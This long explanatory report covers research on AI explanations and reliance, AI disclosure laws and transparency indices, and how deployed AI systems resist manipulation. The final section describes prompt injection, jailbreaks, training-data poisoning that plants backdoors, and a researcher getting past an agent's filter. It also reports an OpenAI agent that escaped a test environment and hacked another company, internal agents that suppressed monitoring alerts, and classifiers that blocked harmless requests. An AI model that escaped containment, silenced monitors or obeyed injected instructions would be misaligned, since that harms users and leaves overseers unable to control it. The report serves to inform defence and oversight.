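Online workers have less training and less at stake than professionals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was to diagnose two patients without AI and six with it. A deliberately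 biased model made the predictions for three of those six. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The explanations may therefore have reduced the biased model's harm to accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave much of the 11.3-point loss.

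According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. That should have been a clear warning, but an explanation can reveal a model's flaw and still fail to change a professional's decision.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so this doesn't rule out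 an effect in particular settings.

It mattered much more who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
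| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, people will find AI advice hardest to judge on the tasks where they most need help.

This research mostly tested earlier AI systems that sorted cases into categories or made a single prediction. Today's language models are far more capable, and they usually give reasons for their answers even when the user doesn't ask.

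### Answers from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared the answers in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave facts in support of the answer and did not claim to describe how the model had reached it, so tests of faithfulness would not apply to them.

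| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65 per cent said they probably would ask one if it gave no explanation, but only 28 per cent if it did.

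The best format depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, about 53 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for explanations alone and 45 per cent for bare answers. If people agreed at the same rates with a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, explanations and sources together would give 74 per cent and sources alone 69 per cent. On that assumption, explanations become more useful as the AI improves. But people might treat a more accurate chatbot differently, and the remaining errors could be the ones that do the most harm.

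*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of explanations on reliance. The 208 participants each saw eight factual claims, along with a language model's verdict on each claim and a score for how certain the model was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

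Participants used 73 per cent of the AI's correct verdicts and 36 per cent of its wrong ones overall. They used 39 per cent of the wrong verdicts when given explanations of the verdict, 32 per cent when given explanations of uncertainty and 36 per cent in the control group. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept explanations from misleading people. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it because every group had the evidence.

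Explanations made people check less. In the control group, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who saw explanations. People seem to have treated an explanation partly as a substitute for looking at the evidence.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports further results from the same experiment. After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about their willingness to depend on the system, which Sun calls *subjective reliance*. It tended to be lower among those who used the evidence more often (a correlation of −0.29) and higher among those who used the explanations more often (0.26).

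Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, and neither establishes cause and effect. Checking the evidence may have exposed mistakes and made people more wary, or wary people may have checked more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Across all participants, higher subjective reliance on the questionnaire went with following the AI more often (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation was negative within each of the three groups. The groups followed the AI about equally often, so these figures can hardly all be right.

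A much larger body of evidence is somewhat more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the small minority of results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. Explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis.

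This does not show that the explanations caused the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Even if explanations did cause the gains, they may have done so by making people follow the AI more often. People gained most from AI when it was better at the task than they were, and following it more often in those cases can raise their scores even if they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

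### When explanations do help

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes less work than doing the task again. Raees and Papangelis describe how people weigh the effort of thinking about advice against the benefit of getting the decision right. For example, checking a route drawn through a maze is much faster than finding one. Similarly, if a system predicts that closing a switch will overload a particular line, and shows the expected load and the line's limit, a grid operator can compare the two numbers and check the forecast load against current readings.

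Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI is right. The highlights save time only if the reader skips that check. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that began with praise and ended in criticism. If the AI highlighted only the praise, a reader could stop there and miss the criticism.

People are also more likely to check advice when the stakes are higher. Raees and Papangelis give the example of advice about an email to one's boss, compared with advice about whether a stranger's tweet is positive. Experiments in which a mistake costs a few cents may therefore underestimate how carefully a grid operator would read an explanation, though an operator in an emergency would also have less time.

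Explanations can also help by exposing an error. Theta, for instance, answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Three of Theta's 12 wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves in this way. People still agreed with those answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

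Similar past cases can also lead people to doubt a prediction. If a system predicts that a transformer will last another year but shows that two of the three most similar transformers failed within months, the operator has a reason to question it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people saw similar examples, highlighted features or no explanation. Only the examples improved overall performance, and they did so in both tasks tested, one using data in tables and the other using text. Other studies have been less encouraging, and Raees and Papangelis list explanations by example among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

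People can use these clues only if they know enough to recognise a mistake. In Bansal and colleagues' study, highlighting the AI's reasons in the book reviews raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious to them. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, but the study did not test whether expertise was the reason.

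Expertise in the subject may not be enough for people to rely on AI appropriately. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew how to diagnose pneumonia, but highlighted areas showing that a model was relying on bone density did not protect them from its errors. They may not have known what the highlighted areas implied about the model's reliability. Raees and Papangelis also list one study in which domain knowledge made reliance less appropriate. A grid operator probably needs to understand both the grid and how the AI system tends to fail, which takes training or experience with the system.

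### Stated uncertainty, sources and deciding first

A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation and quicker to read. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did as well as those who also saw an explanation. But the score has to be accurate, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about nine times in ten. The scores from the model that judged reviews did not match its accuracy well, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to participants.

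People respond to confidence scores even when the scores are unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the model was wrong equally often whether it was certain or uncertain. Participants still used 63 per cent of its high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the others. An overconfident system could mislead people in the same way.

Even an accurate confidence score does not show people which confident answers are wrong, or what the right answer is when confidence is low. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Across studies, the evidence for stating uncertainty is mixed. Confidence scores made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and neither did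 displays of uncertainty in Raees and Papangelis's review.

Sources let people find the right answer for themselves, if they look. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people did click, they were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when they ignored the links, though people who click may simply be more careful. Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign that an answer was reliable. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so the effect could be very different with a chatbot that invented its sources.

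People look at evidence more when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues let participants open the documents in the same window as the verdict, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. That is far more than followed the links in Kim and colleagues' study, although the tasks were too different for a strict comparison. A grid system could likewise display the relevant sensor readings beside its advice. Easy access does not ensure good judgement, though. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants found documents more credible simply because they contained statistics.

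Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, interrupts quick agreement with the AI, for example by requiring users to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance, along with getting a second opinion. Cognitive forcing adds time and effort to every decision, including the many on which the AI is right. A utility could reserve it for switching decisions that might black out a region, and let operators accept routine demand forecasts without it.

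## Does disclosure about AI systems make people trust them more?

Governments that require disclosure about AI often hope it will build trust. When the European Union began enforcing new disclosure rules in August 2026, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called this a step towards AI that "people and businesses can understand and trust", according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Experiments only partly support that hope. People trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, but explaining a government decision could raise trust in the decision.

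The effect of disclosure on trust depends largely on who discloses what, and to whom. For example, a utility might use AI to decide where to cut power in an emergency. The company that built the system could publish its test results for engineers and regulators. The utility could announce that it uses AI for these decisions, and a household that lost power could get a letter saying that AI had recommended the cut. The household will probably read the letter and never see the test results, which are far better evidence of whether the system deserves trust.

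### What developers publish about their models

Many developers release a *system card* or similar document with a new model, describing how they tested it, what risks they found and what safeguards they added. These documents vary widely in what they leave out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their flagship models.

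The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Companies earn points for disclosing facts, even unflattering ones, so a high score does not mean that a model is good or safe.

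The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. This edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026. Eight of the companies in both of the last two editions scored as follows.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
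| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

(Wan and colleagues give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the higher figures fit the published average.)

The overall average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so it seems to have fallen by 17 points in a year. Much of that fall comes from a change in the companies covered. The average for the eight companies in the table fell by only about 6 points, from 53 to 47, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 21.5. Even the 6-point fall is uncertain, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made some others stricter.

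Some companies became more secretive, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Neither disclosed the same information about its 2025 model.

Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, earning 15 per cent of the available points on average, compared with 25 per cent for data on how people use their models and 26 per cent for computing power. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on the results, since a model may score well on questions whose answers it has already seen.

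Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on the index as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks. IBM uses the phrase "enterprise-grade trust" in its advertising. Disclosure may therefore help win these customers' trust, but the index has no data on what buyers think. One company declined to take part because it considered this sort of transparency inappropriate for a business that serves other businesses.

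### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and plans for handling safety incidents. The developer must publish and explain any material change to it within 30 days. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

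Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but JD Supra's *California SB 53* notes that they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

The EU's AI Act covers a broader group, the providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. Each provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Most of the other information it must disclose goes to regulators or to companies that build products on the model.

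| | For the public | For authorities or business customers |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Safety frameworks from large developers, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers' regular assessments of catastrophic risk |
| **European Union** | A summary of each model's training content | Technical documentation, and safety frameworks for the most advanced models from developers that follow the EU's code of practice |

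The confidential reports can be more timely than the public ones. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that large developers must normally send the state's emergency services office a risk assessment every three months. According to Secure Privacy, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation.

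Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains.

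### What developers have done so far

Enforcement seems to have prompted many companies to publish. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five training summaries and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 found and 46 missing. About a third were missing both times, although the lists are preliminary and the researchers may not have found every published summary.

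Many of the published summaries are of little practical use. AIAL grades each one separately for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's summaries for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 each got C and D+. In August, the researchers found that no provider had listed the websites it collected data from, although the official template asks for them. A newspaper publisher could read such a summary and still not know whether the developer had used its articles. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus model got A and A+, which shows that much better summaries are possible.

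*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if obeying it would expose the company to a costlier copyright or privacy case. Under California's training-data law, AB 2013, a developer risks a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, 600,000 times that amount. The EU's much larger fines make breaking the law less attractive, provided that regulators impose them. In late August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

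Safety frameworks pose a different problem because developers can rewrite them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these documents and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the developer's account of each revision. Under a strict test, readers could not identify 64 per cent of the material changes from these accounts. The figure fell to 30 per cent when Zhu accepted a vague reference to the type of commitment.

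Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict test, developers did not identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only person who checked it independently.

These omissions may be legal. California requires developers to justify a material change, and the EU's code requires them to send updates to the AI Office, but neither requires them to list every altered commitment. A hospital that chose a model because its developer promised outside testing could therefore keep trusting that promise after the developer dropped it.

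### Government registers and decisions about citizens

Some public bodies publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Netherlands and Britain later set up national ones. An entry usually describes the system's purpose, the data it uses, the office responsible for it and the part a human official plays in the decision. There is little good evidence on who reads the registers, so nobody can say with confidence that they have changed public trust.

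A register is of little use to people who do not know that an algorithm affected them. Someone who has lost a benefit is unlikely to search a list of government software unless the decision letter mentions it. A journalist or lawyer investigating many such decisions has more reason to look and could use the entry to find out which office to question.

In 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested whether openness about an algorithm makes people trust its decisions, using two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspected case of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the authorities explained its decision. Explanation had a clearer effect on trust than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, so a government could not count on the same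 benefit for every decision.

Access to the code may have mattered less because most people cannot judge code. An explanation is easier to use, but the experiments measured whether people found the decision-making trustworthy, not whether the decisions were right. A clear explanation might persuade someone to accept a false accusation of fraud, much as chatbot explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

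### Admitting to the use of AI

Since August 2026 the EU has also required chatbots to identify themselves as automated systems and deepfakes to carry a label. Research suggests that similar disclosures can reduce trust.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested how people's trust in others changes when those others disclose that they used AI in their work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants judged people and organisations in a range of roles, and some learned that the person or organisation had used AI. The work was the same whether or not they learned this. Across the experiments, participants put less trust in those who disclosed.

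Datbot, a software vendor, reports that trust fell by 18 per cent when investors learned that AI had helped to create a company's advertisement, and by 20 per cent when clients learned that a graphic designer had used AI. The size of the effect may differ in the other scenarios.

Schilke and Reimann explain this loss of trust by *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is behaving in a proper and socially accepted way. For example, a student may feel that grading is a professor's own job and think less of a professor who gives part of it to a machine. The loss of trust persisted when the researchers reworded the disclosure, when participants already knew about the AI, and when disclosure was mandatory instead of voluntary. It was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

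Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. Whether it is better to admit using AI therefore depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a designer by 18 points and exposure would lower it by 30, an invented figure. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60 per cent (18 ÷ 30). Other figures would give a different threshold, but whenever the chance of exposure is below it, honest designers lose clients to secretive ones. A law that requires everyone to disclose could remove that disadvantage, but only if regulators catch enough of those who ignore it.

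UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments, published in 2022 as *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, in which people also trusted news less when they believed AI had written it. Grimmelikhuijsen's results look more favourable to disclosure, but they concern explanations of how an algorithm reached a decision. Such an explanation gives people something to assess and a reason to accept the decision, which a bare statement that AI was involved does not. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will shrink as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

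### Does lower trust mean that disclosure has failed?

These experiments count against disclosure as a way to make people trust AI more. But if the aim is calibrated trust, a fall in trust may be the right result. A client who paid for a designer's own work and received an AI image had trusted the designer too much, and the designer's admission corrected this.

The work in Schilke and Reimann's experiments was the same with and without the disclosure, so participants were not reacting to a visible drop in quality. They may have reasonably suspected that a professor who used AI had read the essays less carefully, but they may equally have penalised a professor who checked every grade. To separate these explanations, researchers could vary how well the person had supervised the AI and see whether disclosure reduced trust more in careless supervisors than in careful ones. This would be a version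 of Jacovi and colleagues' test of whether trust responds to trustworthiness.

The news experiments come closer to such a test because some headlines were true and others false. People were more likely to reject an AI-written headline whether it was true or false, which suggests general suspicion more than better judgement.

General suspicion can still be useful if AI is unreliable enough. Suppose a label makes readers reject an extra tenth of AI-written headlines, whether true or false. If 90 headlines in 100 are true, readers reject nine more true headlines and one more false headline. If only 40 are true, they reject four more true headlines and six more false ones. A label that stated how often the publisher's AI-written stories had needed correction would help readers judge which case was closer to their own.

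The evidence therefore does not fully support either view. A label that says only that AI was used probably lowers trust too indiscriminately to help people tell good AI work from bad, but lower trust does not by itself prove harm. People may also have a right to know they are dealing with a machine, regardless of how this affects their trust.

### How disclosure can work without public readers

Disclosure about AI can inform people who never read it, if experts examine it and the public hears what they find. Similarly, few customers read a company's accounts, but auditors and journalists may expose a fraud and warn everyone else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that graded assessments of safety frameworks can help regulators find gaps in the rules, investors judge a company's exposure to risk, and businesses see what liabilities they might take on with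 a model.

There is good evidence that such experts read what developers publish. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported this finding, so radio listeners could learn of it without reading the companies' frameworks.

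OpenAI stated in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared this with OpenAI's published framework and alleged that the company had broken a law, SB 53, by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published both documents.

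Regulators can use published documents too. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after one of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. He brought the case under state law on unfair business practices and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had itself announced the incident in July. The lawsuit also cites the company's later disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

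These cases show that disclosure reaches people who can act on it. None includes a measure of public trust before and after, so they do not show that the public came to trust the right companies. Outside experts also depend on what developers choose to reveal, and O'Neill's warning that transparency may not limit deception applies to them too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate its models' risks if no outsider can check, but considers the incentive to mislead weak because a written record can help regulators if the claims later prove false.

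OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its detailed reports on the Hugging Face incident as proof of its openness, while the attorney general used the company's disclosures as evidence against it. A rival that sees this might decide to publish only what the law requires. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but a developer can comply and still keep much of its evidence from outside experts.

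## How well do deployed AI systems withstand deliberate manipulation?

Leading AI systems have become much harder to manipulate, but skilled testers still get past the defences of many of them. The effort needed depends on the developer, the type of attack and how hard the developer has tried to stop that type. Developers' published results can make a system look safer than it is, because many tests repeat attacks that the developer has already had a chance to block.

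### Attacks on data, inputs and instructions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, which gives engineers and standards bodies a common vocabulary. The taxonomy covers both predictive AI, which sorts things into categories or makes forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text or images (HSToday, *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*). Attackers can strike at any stage from training to deployment.

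Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model makes an error. An attacker might shift dozens of temperature readings on a power grid, each by too little to look odd, so that the model forecasts low demand for a freezing evening. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from during training. The taxonomy also covers privacy breaches, in which attackers extract confidential information, and abuse, in which they use a system to cause harm.

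Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through language, but in a jailbreak a user works against the model's developer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. The user's AI agent reads the outsider's hidden instructions and may then leak private data, delete files or send messages. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without the user doing anything.

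In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed across language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, in which case the huge data sets behind large models would offer some protection. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, poisoning the largest data set in the study would have taken about 43 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest.

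The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned the data for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts an existing model. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading systems, and an attacker must first get the documents into the training data. But a developer that collects text from across the internet cannot inspect all of it.

### Training a model to resist

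Adversarial training, the best-known defence against evasion, sets the model this problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The attacker adds a change δ, of size at most ε, to x. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the training examples.

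For each example, the training program searches for the permitted change that makes the model's answer worst. It then adjusts the model to do better on that altered example and searches again, because the adjustment may have created a new weakness.

In adversarial training, the developer chooses what kind of change an attacker can make to an input and the maximum size of that change, ε. The model learns to resist only attacks within those limits. In image recognition, the developer might set ε so low that nobody would notice the change. No comparable limit exists for a jailbreak, since the attacker can type anything. Developers of language models often collect attacks that worked and train on those instead.

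Training a model on more prompt injections does not always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools. Against a small language model, PISmith produced 7,132 working prompt injections and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

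Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the researchers' other three comparisons. They think the tools tend to find one trick that works and then reword it thousands of times, so training on the results protects very well against a few tricks but leaves the system vulnerable to others.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard prompt injections succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The agent still completed ordinary tasks about as often, at 65 per cent after the training compared with 62 per cent before.

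### A guarantee for small changes

Adversarial training cannot prove that no better attack exists. *Randomised smoothing* can, within limits, for a model that chooses between fixed categories. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change by an attacker gets lost in the noise and can shift only a few votes. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the winning answer stays the same as long as the attacker's change is smaller than the *certified radius*:

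R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the amount of noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. The inverse-normal function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the function gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A closer vote gives a weaker guarantee, and with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 the radius falls to about 0.13.

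To measure the size of a change, one squares the change to each number in the input, adds the squares and takes the square root. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which usually run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 to one number, or of about 0.0017 to every number. The second change is less than half the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store.

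The developer can enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but the noise hides what is in the picture, so the model makes more mistakes. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer will change, so a classifier that is wrong about the original photograph will stay wrong throughout the radius.

Language models mostly fall outside this kind of guarantee. Inserting the word "not" reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning, so no simple measure of distance separates harmless edits from dangerous ones. Versions of smoothing for text exist, but they cover limited edits, such as a set number of altered words, and an attacker can write a whole new page. Language models also do not choose from a short list of answers, so it is hard to define the winning vote for a long report, and harder still for an agent's sequence of fifty actions.

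### Filters and limits on what an agent can do

Many developers use separate models, called *classifiers*, to monitor the main one. An input classifier checks what the model receives from users and documents, and an output classifier checks the answer before anyone sees it. Others read the main model's activations, as OpenAI began doing with GPT-5.6 to detect attempts at cyberattacks.

Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has classifiers that block some cybersecurity and biology requests, which an older Claude model then answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these blocks fell by about 55 per cent from the previous version, while Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, many of the requests blocked earlier were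 harmless.

A filter can disrupt an agent's work as much as the attack it is meant to stop. PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, along with any information in it that the agent needs. In one test that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard stopped slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16 per cent of its users' tasks.

Developers can also restrict an agent's actions, for instance by running it in a sealed environment or requiring a person to approve important ones. Anthropic's Auto Mode combines this approach with filtering. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that one layer scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 through a web browser succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without Auto Mode, and none succeeded in 129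 test scenarios with it.

Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Real attackers look for scenarios outside the sample. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm also recorded no successful attacks when it tested Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then broke Auto Mode in most of a small number of attempts.

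Rehberger set up a website so that the agent, taking reasonable steps to carry out an ordinary request, ended up running his code. He hid no malicious instruction that a filter could have found. A strict limit on what the code could reach would have reduced the harm, however the agent came to run it.

### Attackers who study the defence

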